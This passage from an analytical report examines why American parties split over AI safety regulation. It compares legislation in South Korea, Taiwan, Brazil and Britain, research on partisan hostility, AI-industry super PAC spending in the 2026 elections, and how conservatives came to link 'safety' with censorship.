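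| Britain | No | Mostly | No | No |
| Canada | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Australia | No | Mostly | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Taiwan | Yes, with a premier | Mostly | No | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | No | Yes |

When two parties compete for power, each has a reason to attack the other, because one side's loss is the other's gain. Parties that expect to govern in coalition have to be more careful not to alienate potential partners. But Britain, Canada and Australia also have two main contenders for power, so two-party competition alone cannot explain why they differ from the United States.

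In polls, most Republican voters wanted more AI regulation than Trump provided, which is evidence that primaries did not push Republican legislators away from Democrats on AI safety. Primaries make legislators answer to their party's most committed voters, so they could have had that effect if those voters had demanded opposition to AI safety rules.

Federalism gave the American parties a specific issue to fight over, federal preemption, which arises only because California, New York and other states can pass their own AI laws. The British Parliament can legislate on AI for the whole country, so Britain has had no such dispute. However, Canada and Australia are also federations, and their national parties have not made provincial or state AI laws a major issue. Federalism therefore seems to have shaped the American dispute but not to have been enough to produce it.

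### Cross-national evidence on hostility between parties

Perhaps American institutions produce general hostility, which then spreads to any new issue. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party or its supporters. They usually measure it by asking people to rate each party on a scale, then comparing people's ratings of their own party with their ratings of the others.

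Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, combined 149 surveys from 12 rich democracies over about four decades. On a 100-point scale, Americans who identified with a party rated their own an average of 27.4 points above the other in 1978 and 56.3 points in 2020. The table gives the average trend for seven of the countries.

| Country | Form of executive | Change in points per decade | 95% confidence interval |
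|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Presidential | +5.6 | 3.7 to 7.5 |
| Switzerland | Council chosen by parliament for a fixed term | +5.1 | −2.4 to 12.6 |
| France | Semi-presidential | +2.6 | −0.1 to 5.3 |
| Canada | Parliamentary | +1.5 | −0.7 to 3.8 |
| Australia | Parliamentary | −0.5 | −2.8 to 1.7 |
| Britain | Parliamentary | −1.1 | −7.8 to 5.6 |
| Germany | Parliamentary | −3.7 | −4.3 to −3.1 |

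The American trend was the steepest of the 12 and differed significantly from those of Canada, Australia, Britain and Germany. The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because question wording and response scales varied. When Boxell and colleagues converted every answer to a five-point scale, Switzerland moved ahead of the United States. *Affective Polarization in Comparative and Longitudinal Perspective* (Garzia, Ferreira Da Silva and Maye, 2023) used data from 18 democracies over six decades and also found that hostility had risen in the United States and some other countries but not everywhere.

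These results fit the idea that the American parties were unusually prone to conflict. They give little support to presidentialism as an explanation, because the United States had the same presidential constitution in 1978, when hostility was about half as strong. Among the factors Boxell and colleagues compared across the 12 countries, the trend in polarization among politicians was most clearly associated with the trend among voters. They stress that 12 countries are too few for firm conclusions, and hostile voters may also push politicians apart.

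The level of hostility between parties is different from how fast it increases. *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities*, by Gidron, Adams and Horne, measures dislike of opposing parties on a scale from 0 to 10, using 76 election surveys from 20 Western democracies between 1996 and 2015. The United States averaged 6.69, the eighth highest score and slightly above the mean of 6.25. Spain had the highest score, 7.34, and the Netherlands the lowest, 5.03.

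Gidron and colleagues found more hostility in countries whose electoral districts elect few members. Hostility was about half a point higher on the 10-point scale in a typical country with few members per district than in a typical country with many, after allowing for unemployment, inequality and the distance between parties' positions. They did not conclude that electoral rules cause hostility, because the rules hardly changed within any country during the period. Their book (Gidron, Adams and Horne 2020) again linked hostility to majoritarian elections.

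This finding cannot explain the contrast over AI. Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States all elect their lower houses from single-member districts and scored above average for hostility. If these traits were enough to divide parties over a new technology, the British, Canadian and Australian parties should have divided as well.

*Patterns of Affective Polarization toward Parties and Leaders across the Democratic World* (Reiljan, Garzia and colleagues, 2023) compared presidential and parliamentary systems using surveys from 102 elections in 40 democracies. It measured feelings about parties and their leaders separately. With other factors held constant, hostility between parties was lower in presidential systems than in parliamentary ones. Hostility towards leaders was not significantly lower, so it made up a larger share of the overall hostility in presidential systems.

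Reiljan and colleagues divided the score for leaders by the score for parties. The average was 0.87, so people were usually more divided over parties than over leaders. Presidential government raised this ratio by 0.09. The United States was the only country significantly above 1, and its 2016 election had the highest ratio, 1.13. However, only ten of the 102 elections were presidential by their definition, and three of those ten were American.

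The result suggests that the presidency has a narrower role, turning a dispute about policy into one about a person. The Annenberg survey is consistent with this, since the gap between Democrats and Republicans was far wider when the question named Trump and Harris than when it was only about regulation.

*Divide and Conquer* (Aköz, Arbatli and Rosenberg, 2022) is less favourable to presidential systems. Aköz and colleagues argue that party leaders in parliamentary countries have to campaign on their party's existing policies, while presidential candidates are freer to choose what the campaign is about. In their cross-national analysis, presidential elections were more likely than parliamentary ones to affect polarization among citizens. The two findings are compatible, since a presidential campaign could raise hostility from a lower starting point. They also found the strongest effect where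 polarization was initially low, and it was not low in the United States in 2024.

None of these researchers asked about AI. Their work can show that Americans have become unusually hostile to the other party, but not that this hostility divided politicians over frontier models.

### South Korea's near-unanimous vote

South Korea is the most direct test, because it has a powerful president, two dominant parties and a recent history of bitter conflict between them. On 26 December 2024, its National Assembly passed a general AI law. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour, 1 voted against and 3 abstained, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* also reports 260 votes in favour.

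The Assembly has 300 seats, so 40 members did not vote for the law. Even if all 40 belonged to President Yoon Suk Yeol's People Power Party, which held 108 seats, 68 of its members voted in favour.

South Korea's AI Framework Act became law in very poor conditions for cooperation. The opposition controlled the Assembly, President Yoon declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December. But most of the negotiation was over by then. According to the law firm Yulchon, a committee had unanimously approved the text, which combined 19 bills, on 26 November. The acting president could have vetoed it in January, but the government promulgated it on 21 January 2025, as Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

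The presidency then changed parties in June 2025, and the law remained in place. In December the Assembly amended it, mainly to provide a legal basis for initiatives the government had already announced, according to MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The new president's party had voted for the original law, which weakens this as evidence of restraint.

The vote is also weak evidence of what individual members thought, because South Korean leaders have strong control over their parties and an agreement between leaders can produce a nearly unanimous result. The law also requires fairly little of companies. It promotes the industry as well as regulating it. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small fraction of California's.

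### Taiwan and Brazil

Taiwan has a directly elected president, who appoints a premier. President Lai Ching-te belongs to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), while the Kuomintang (KMT) and the smaller Taiwan People's Party together control the legislature. Under this divided government, the legislature passed a basic law on AI on 23 December 2025. Ko Ju-chun, a KMT legislator, led the effort, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan passes first AI Basic Law to regulate technology* (2025). The cabinet had prepared its own draft, and Lai promulgated the law three weeks later, as Stanford CDDRL's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* records.

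The parties did split over one clause, which named the authority responsible for AI. The two opposition parties chose the National Science and Technology Council, and DPP legislators objected that basic laws do not usually name an authority (Taipei Times, 2025). The cabinet had wanted to give the job to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, according to Chuang and Kuo's *Taiwan's AI Basic Act passed, but poses further questions about AI regulations*.

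Taiwan's parties fought over who would run AI policy while agreeing that there should be a law. But the law had 20 articles and no detailed means of enforcement, so they had little else to fight about.

Brazil has a president, many parties and a federal system. Its Senate approved an AI bill on 10 December 2024, and the law firm TozziniFreire calls the approval unanimous in *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The Senate apparently used a symbolic vote, which passes a bill without recording how each member voted. "Unanimous" therefore probably means that no senator forced a count, which is weaker evidence of agreement than South Korea's 260 recorded votes.

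The bill's history is better evidence of cooperation. Rodrigo Pacheco, a centrist, introduced it, and Eduardo Gomes, a senator from former president Jair Bolsonaro's Liberal Party, wrote the version that passed. Before it passed, right-wing senators got social media algorithms removed from the list of high-risk systems. As with Idaho's law on pretrial software, the parties agreed after the sponsors dropped the most divisive part.

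In the lower house, the special committee on the bill elected its chair unanimously in May 2025. Its three vice-chairs came from the right-wing Novo party, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's Workers' Party and Bolsonaro's party, according to the Brazilian company Brownpipe. The house did not hold the vote planned for 27 May 2026 because its president, Hugo Motta, wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*.

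There was also a constitutional problem, because only the executive can propose laws that create administrative bodies. Lula's government therefore had to send a separate bill in December 2025, as the law firm Barbieri Advogados explains in *Brazil's AI Act*. In late August 2026, during the election campaign, the bill's lead author in the lower house, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still promoting it, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), but no vote had been scheduled.

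Tsebelis would expect a delay like Brazil's when two chambers and a president must all agree. The delay does not appear to reflect a split between left and right, although a recorded vote in the lower house could still reveal one.

The experience of these three countries is evidence against the claim that electing a president separately is enough to divide parties over AI. It does not establish that American parties would have agreed on the same kind of law, or South Korean parties on a stricter one. Congress also passed mild AI legislation with little trouble when, in January 2021, large majorities of both parties backed a law coordinating federal AI research as part of a defence bill.

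### The American and British institutes compared

The British and American AI safety institutes allow a closer comparison because they began within a day of each other with similar tasks. Kamala Harris, then the Democratic vice president, announced the American institute in London on 1 November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, launched the British one the next day at his AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of a taskforce his government had set up that spring with £100 million.

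| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department |
| Legal basis | Ministers' general powers, no statute of its own | The department's existing powers, no statute of its own |
| Next party in government | Labour, July 2024 | Republicans, January 2025 |
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 |
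| What the new government kept | Tests of frontier models, voluntary access and the institute's chair | Tests for cyber and weapons risks, and voluntary agreements with companies |
| What it changed | Ended work on bias and free speech, added a team on criminal misuse | Added work on foreign AI systems and on resisting foreign regulation |

Neither institute had much legal protection. In July 2024 a US Senate committee approved a bipartisan bill to establish the American institute in law, but the full Senate never voted on it. Labour ministers spoke of putting the British institute into law but had not done so by mid-2026. The new government in each country could therefore have closed its predecessor's institute without the legislature's approval.

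Both governments instead removed "safety" from the name, put more weight on national security and kept testing models. They differed mainly in how they explained the change. Britain's minister stressed continuity, while Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation for too long. Leadership also changed less in Britain. Ian Hogarth, whom Sunak's government had chosen to lead the taskforce, stayed on as chair under Labour, while the American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after Trump took office.

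The United States reversed course more sharply than Britain on mandatory reporting. Biden's order had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report their safety tests, and Trump cancelled that requirement. Sunak had imposed no such duty on companies, so Labour had nothing comparable to cancel. The two new governments dealt in nearly the same way with the parts of their inherited policy that were nearly identical.

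A serious weakness of this comparison is that power moved from right to left in Britain and from left to right in the United States. Labour had promised stricter rules than the Conservatives, while the Republicans had promised to repeal the Democrats' rules. Britain's continuity may therefore owe more to which party won in 2024 than to parliamentary government. A fairer test would be a right-wing British government inheriting binding rules from Labour, which has not happened yet.

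### How the institutional explanations fare on the four tests

The presidency and weak party discipline both existed long before the split over AI, so they meet the minimum requirement that a cause come before its effect. But neither changed between 2021, when Biden kept Trump's AI orders, and 2025, when Trump cancelled Biden's, so they cannot explain why the split happened when it did, though they may have made it easier.

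The simple claim that presidential government polarizes AI safety policy fails, because South Korea's parties agreed, Taiwan's disagreed mainly about who should be in charge, and Brazil's have cooperated so far. These cases don't rule the claim out entirely, since none of these countries has tried to impose rules as demanding as those in dispute in Washington. Party discipline is a slightly better explanation. British leaders have kept the subject away from decisive votes, although South Korea suggests that disciplined parties can also agree in public.

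**Differences inside the United States.** Some states passed AI laws with support from both parties, while others divided along party lines. Separately elected governors and primaries cannot explain this difference, because every state elects its governor separately and holds primaries in some form.

The case that presidential government polarized AI safety policy is strongest on mechanism. Biden's executive order and Trump's revocation of it show policy changing with the president, and Lee's research on the Senate gives a reason to expect parties to divide over whatever a president adopts. The evidence on party discipline is mixed. Republican leaders started much of the conflict, but members not bound by party discipline did much of the work across party lines.

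The presidency therefore probably widened a disagreement that already existed and tied it to Trump and Biden personally. It does not explain why Republicans and Democrats took the sides they did, because a president can order companies to report safety tests as easily as he can cancel such an order.

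## Campaign money and the tech industry's alliances: spending records

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections, but they spent on both parties and disagreed with each other about regulation. The presidency does not explain why Republicans became the party that resists AI rules, and campaign money would explain it better if the industry had mainly funded Republicans. Republicans would then have had a reason to oppose regulation, and Democrats would have had a reason to run against the industry.

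### Why American law permits super PACs

American law treats giving money to a candidate differently from spending money to help one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress cap donations to candidates, because a large gift could buy favours, but not spending, which it considered a form of political speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court gave corporations and unions the same freedom to spend, provided they act independently of the candidate. Two months later, a federal appeals court reasoned in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending does not corrupt, a group that does nothing else may accept donations of any size.

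A super PAC is a political group that buys advertisements, leaflets and text messages for or against candidates without coordinating them with any campaign. In 2025–26, an individual could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 per election and a corporation could give nothing, but either could give any amount to a super PAC. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

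Donors who want privacy can instead give to certain nonprofits, which can spend on elections without naming their funders, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker. These nonprofits can also pass money to a super PAC, whose filings then show only the nonprofit's name.

The table compares the American rules with those at the most recent general elections in Britain (2024), Canada (2025) and Germany (2025).

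| Country | Donations | Spending limits | Television and radio advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Capped for candidates, unlimited for super PACs | None for super PACs, or for candidates who decline public funding | Anyone may buy it |
| Britain | No cap, but donors must be British voters or organisations | About £34 million for a party contesting every seat in Great Britain; under £1 million nationwide for an outside group | Banned, though parties get free broadcasts |
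| Canada | Individuals only, up to C$1,750 a year to each party | Roughly C$35 million for a national party; about C$600,000 for an outside group | Parties may buy a limited amount of reserved time |
| Germany | No cap, and companies may give | None | Parties get free time on public channels and may buy time at cost on private ones |

An American-style AI super PAC would be of little use in Britain or Canada. Britain's spending limit for outside groups is a small fraction of what one American network spent against a single candidate in New York.

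Germany fits the argument less well. It does not cap company donations to parties or party spending, yet its main parties have not split over AI safety. Loose donation rules are evidently not enough to polarize the issue. German parties also depend less on donors than American candidates do, because the state provides much of their income.

### The donors and their committees

Leading the Future, the largest AI influence network, supports a single national AI law that would override stricter state laws. It launched in August 2025, and by April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The FEC filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show that its super PACs raised about $81 million. The difference probably includes pledges and money for its nonprofit, Build American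 AI, which does not have to disclose its donors.

Four people provided about $75 million of the disclosed total. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The main committee passes money to two super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans.

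Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards and has the same structure. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads its Democratic arm, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads its Republican arm. Their parent nonprofit said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Most of the donors are unknown.

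Anthropic has disclosed giving the nonprofit $20 million on the condition that the money not go towards elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The gift can still support election spending indirectly, because it can pay for general campaigning and free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and five employees also gave the network's super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

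Meta concentrated on state politics. AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) reports that the company put $65 million into two committees to help state candidates it considered friendly to AI. Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates* quotes a Meta spokesman complaining that California's "regulatory environment could stifle innovation". But both committees were still dormant in late June, and *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta, on state races in Texas and Illinois.

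The filings show who gave money more clearly than who received it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission hid which firms made their advertisements by sending over 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies registered on the same day.

### Spending by party

The next table divides each network's spending by the candidate's party. The figures for Leading the Future come from Citation Needed. Those for Public First are totals from the candidate lists for its two party arms, up to 1 December 2026, in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and *Defending Our Values PAC*.

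| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| For Democrats | $10.6 million | $17.9 million |
| Against Democrats | $8.2 million | None |
| For Republicans | $18.8 million | $7.0 million |
| Against Republicans | None | $1.4 million |
| Total | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

A single Democratic primary accounts for much of the apparent partisan split in spending, in which the network opposed to strict rules favoured Republicans and the network that wanted them favoured Democrats. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the state's frontier AI law, was running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Think Big spent $8.2 million against him and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million for him, but neither sum could help a Republican win the seat.

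Excluding the race in one Manhattan district, both networks spent more to support Republicans than Democrats. Republicans received 64% of Leading the Future's supportive spending and 71% of that of Public First, the network close to Anthropic. Public First's spending makes sense if it thought it needed more Republican votes.

Public First spent $1 million to help Celeste Maloy of Utah before her primary in June 2026. In December she was the only Republican leading the SAFE AI Act, a draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Leading the Future spent $260,000 on Jay Obernolte in May, weeks before he released a draft law that included preemption. Obernolte already favoured preemption, so that money looks like a reward to an ally. Maloy may also have been an ally of Public First before it spent money on her race.

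The disclosed figures may understate Leading the Future's preference for Republicans. In May it endorsed 16 state legislators, all Republicans, and supported them through its nonprofit, which did not have to report the amounts. Smaller groups also took sides, including the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, which backed Republican Senate candidates in at least four competitive races.

### How the candidates fared

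Many of the candidates whom the AI industry backed in the primaries would have won anyway. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* records that every candidate backed by AI super PACs won in the primaries of 19 May, as did all four in the Texas run-offs a week later. But Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that two of American Mission's Texas candidates, on whom it spent almost $1.3 million, avoided a run-off by winning more than half the vote, which suggests that their races were never close. Fortune (2026) reported that AI and cryptocurrency companies "spent big and lost often" in the Illinois Democratic primaries, where contests were harder.

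Bores's race for Congress is the best-known test, and it gave neither side a clear victory. Three AI-focused groups spent nearly $19 million for Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, who also supports regulation and campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then mostly avoided competitive races. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was about $5 million for the Republican Darline Graham, who lost South Carolina's Senate election. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

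Stan adds that most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques in an Alabama primary, and he lost in November. It did better in Colorado, where it spent $600,000 against the Republican Gabe Evans, who lost his seat to a Democrat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists losing Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas whom Alliance for a Better Future had supported.

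These results are weak evidence about the power of AI money, since Republicans lost close races across the country that night. They do suggest that the money could not overcome a strong national swing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Silicon Valley's move towards Trump

Technology executives disliked regulation long before many of them supported Trump. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2019), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed more than 600 founders and heads of technology companies. Most were Democrats who supported higher taxes on the rich and liberal social policies, but they were much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats were. Some could therefore switch parties while keeping the same views on regulation.

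A visible group of technology investors and executives backed Trump in 2024. David Sacks, an investor and podcast host, held a fundraiser for him at his San Francisco home in June. Elon Musk endorsed Trump on 13 July and spent more than $250 million on the election. On 16 July, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced that they would back Trump too, complaining about Biden's policies on cryptocurrency, AI and the taxation of unrealised investment gains. Horowitz said in October that he would also donate to support Kamala Harris, and many technology workers remained Democrats.

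After winning, Trump made Sacks his White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks helped write the July 2025 AI Action Plan and pressed for preemption. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear to win rules that would suit it. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with Sacks' views on regulation while backing candidates from both parties.

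Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Meta and Amazon each gave the same amount as companies. In September 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's main super PAC, according to a news report that techyes reposted. That was as much as they gave Leading the Future. The industry's congressional money went to both parties, but its largest known gift to a president's political operation went to Trump's, and he was also making most federal AI policy.

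In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support an international effort to control the speed of automated AI development. In September the heads of the leading laboratories began to ask for a slowdown, which Trump's advisers opposed. Amodei made the call, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it.

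In November, Amodei set out his proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Laboratories would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

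There are reasons to doubt how much the companies had changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the White House's September accord on policing themselves. Musk's position is especially hard to interpret, because The Next Web (2026) reported in July that he was among the donors to Innovation Council Action, a new group that planned to spend about $100 million against regulation. None of the four executives was among Leading the Future's main donors. Investors, who supplied most of its money, can lose from a slowdown that a well-established laboratory could withstand.

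### Whether the money moved the parties

The timing seriously weakens the idea that money caused the split. The parties already differed over regulation in 2022, and in December 2023 Trump promised at a rally in Iowa to cancel Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Sacks' fundraiser came six months after the rally, and Leading the Future was formed 20 months after it. Trump also linked the order to censorship of Americans' speech at the rally, a reason that had little to do with the industry's costs.

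Musk's case also counts against the idea that large donors simply bought policy. He was Trump's largest known donor in 2024, yet that August he publicly supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks. If donors had been buying policy, Trump should have softened his opposition to AI safety measures after Musk joined him.

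Money could still have strengthened a position that Republicans already held. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, donations had no significant effect or an effect in the unexpected direction. In their own analysis of votes, donations explained very little after controlling for legislators' party and existing views.

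That method would not work for AI safety because Congress has held so few votes on it. The Senate's 99–1 vote against a ban on state AI laws leaves almost no variation to explain, and the stricter bills have not reached the floor.

Random assignment separates the effect of donations from donors' tendency to give to politicians who already support them. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a campaign group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. The attendees were donors, but the researchers chose at random which offices to tell. Offices that knew they would be meeting donors were three to four times as likely to send a senior official. Money therefore seems to buy access more reliably than votes. Access can matter a great deal on a technical subject like frontier AI, where few legislators have expertise,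 but donors to both parties get it.

#### Fear of being the next target

A super PAC may also influence politicians it never spends against. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, argue that an interest group can threaten to help a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the group does not have to spend anything, so its influence does not appear in spending records. Leading the Future apparently hoped for this effect when it campaigned against Bores. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the campaign was a warning to other politicians that the industry would target anyone who led a push for regulation without its input.

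However, fear of attack spending would probably have reduced polarization. Leading the Future spent all of its attack money against one Democrat. If Democrats had heeded the warning, they would have dropped their bills and moved closer to Republicans. Instead, their proposals became stricter during 2026. Candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after the June primaries, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and Bores said that the spending against him had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

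Some members may still have kept quiet. A legislator who drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign has no reason to announce it, so the decision would not appear in voting or spending records. Republicans who favour safety rules also had more to fear from Trump endorsing a primary opponent than from Leading the Future. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the similar cryptocurrency super PACs drew much of their power in Congress from fear, which their losses have weakened. If the same is true of AI money, more Republicans should be willing to sponsor safety bills in 2027.

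Voters could learn little from the advertising about each party's position on AI. One American Mission advertisement, for example, promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and "Trump conservative" without explicitly mentioning AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

The spending may have had a different effect on Democrats, by giving them an opponent to run against. "Data Center Darline" worked as an insult partly because AI companies' money was supporting Graham. This could explain why, between 2024 and 2026, Democratic voters came to dislike AI companies more than Republican voters did, but not the older gap over regulation.

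If Republican leaders were simply following the industry, they should have moved when the laboratories' best-known executives asked for slower development. Cruz and Thune did negotiate over a safety bill that month, but Trump called the danger a hoax and the talks stalled. Republicans may instead have been following investors, who had donated more. It is at least as likely that the party's position had come to depend on Trump and its own supporters' suspicions, and no longer on the companies' approval.

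### Regulating companies at home and abroad

The companies' size and location might matter more than their donations. Most of the companies affected by British or Australian proposals for frontier AI rules are foreign, while those affected by proposals in Congress are American employers whose staff, shareholders and suppliers vote. American politicians therefore have more reason to fight over the rules, even without donations.

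California is a good test because most of the leading laboratories are there and Democrats control the state. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047 despite opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the US House, also opposed it, and eight other California Democrats in Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it in September and signed a narrower law a year later. Hosting the industry evidently made some Democrats resist a safety bill, which split the governing party but did not make the issue a contest between Democrats and Republicans.

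Hosting AI companies also gives a country's voters reasons to resent them. On the day of the 2026 midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These votes were about local land, electricity and water rather than catastrophic risk.

Tech companies can find allies in government even where campaign money matters much less. In the European Union's 2023 negotiations, the French and German governments, each lobbied by a young company, resisted binding rules.

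Mistral was founded in Paris in April 2023. Cédric O, President Emmanuel Macron's former minister for digital affairs, advised the company and owned shares in it. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the EU should regulate the uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone. Macron made a similar case in December 2023, after negotiators had reached a deal, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer invented. France held out for changes until early February 2024.

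Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, relied more on German industry. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from a group that included Bosch, the software company SAP and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also wanted the law to cover applications rather than models. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, publicly supported the company and its argument.

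Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *Trojan horses* (2024) that American technology companies had benefited from the start-ups' access to ministers. Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, led some members of the European Parliament to suspect the same. But the two start-ups did not get everything they wanted, because the final law kept binding duties on general-purpose models. The strictest duties were reserved for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and no European model is known to have reached that level when negotiators agreed on the law.

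Habeck belonged to the Greens, whose members in the European Parliament supported binding rules for these models. A German Green minister and a centrist French president took the side Republicans take in Washington because each had a company at home to protect. The two companies had persuaded governments rather than a single party, and the main party groups in the European Parliament stayed united against the governments' position.

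South Korea also has its own large AI developers, including Naver and LG, and its parties still agreed on an AI law, though a mild one. Having AI companies at home can explain why governments want softer rules, and why American politicians argue about frontier AI more than British politicians do. But it did not divide the parties in Europe or South Korea, and in the United States both parties can seek support from the same companies.

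## Chatbot bias and partisan media: evidence from texts and audiences

In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel Biden's AI order and to stop people using AI to censor Americans (Defense One, 2024). Campaign money and the design of the presidency do not easily explain why he brought up censorship. Many Republicans suspected that the left was using AI policy to control political speech. If they extended that suspicion to rules about severe harm, the parties could have split over those rules even though their voters feared the same dangers.

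### How "safety" became a suspect word

Social media companies call the departments that remove harmful posts "trust and safety" teams. Republicans had for years accused these teams of silencing conservatives, and in 2022 Missouri sued the Biden administration for pressing the companies to take posts down. When officials began to talk about AI safety in 2023, conservatives who had followed that dispute had reason to be wary of the word "safety."

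Biden's order covered both bias and severe harm. TIME described it as an attempt to tackle threats to civil rights, privacy and national security. The requirement to report safety tests of the most powerful models concerned severe harm, but the order also led to a rule against discrimination by AI in health programmes. A politician who disliked one part of the order could condemn all of it.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of historical figures with the wrong race or sex. Writing for Google, Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for cases where a range would be wrong. Gemini had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.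 Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke".

Google's explanation partly supports the critics, since deliberate tuning caused the mistake. But the pictures had no bearing on whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon, and they appeared two months after Trump's pledge.

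The platform the Republican Party (2024) adopted in July contained two sentences on AI. In the first, the party promised to repeal Biden's order, arguing that it hinders innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". In the second, it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Neither sentence mentioned the safety tests that developers would no longer have to report after the repeal.

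Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, argued in R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order* that Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" by acting through a 110-page order instead of working with Congress. The platform does not show whether Republicans objected more to Biden's methods or to his ideas about bias, because repealing the order would address both.

Republicans soon made the censorship charge against people who worked on severe harm from AI. RAND, a research organisation that has studied whether AI could help people plan biological attacks, helped draft Biden's order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz asked RAND to list its federal grants for work on misinformation or AI, and linked its role in the order to a "censorship agenda", according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

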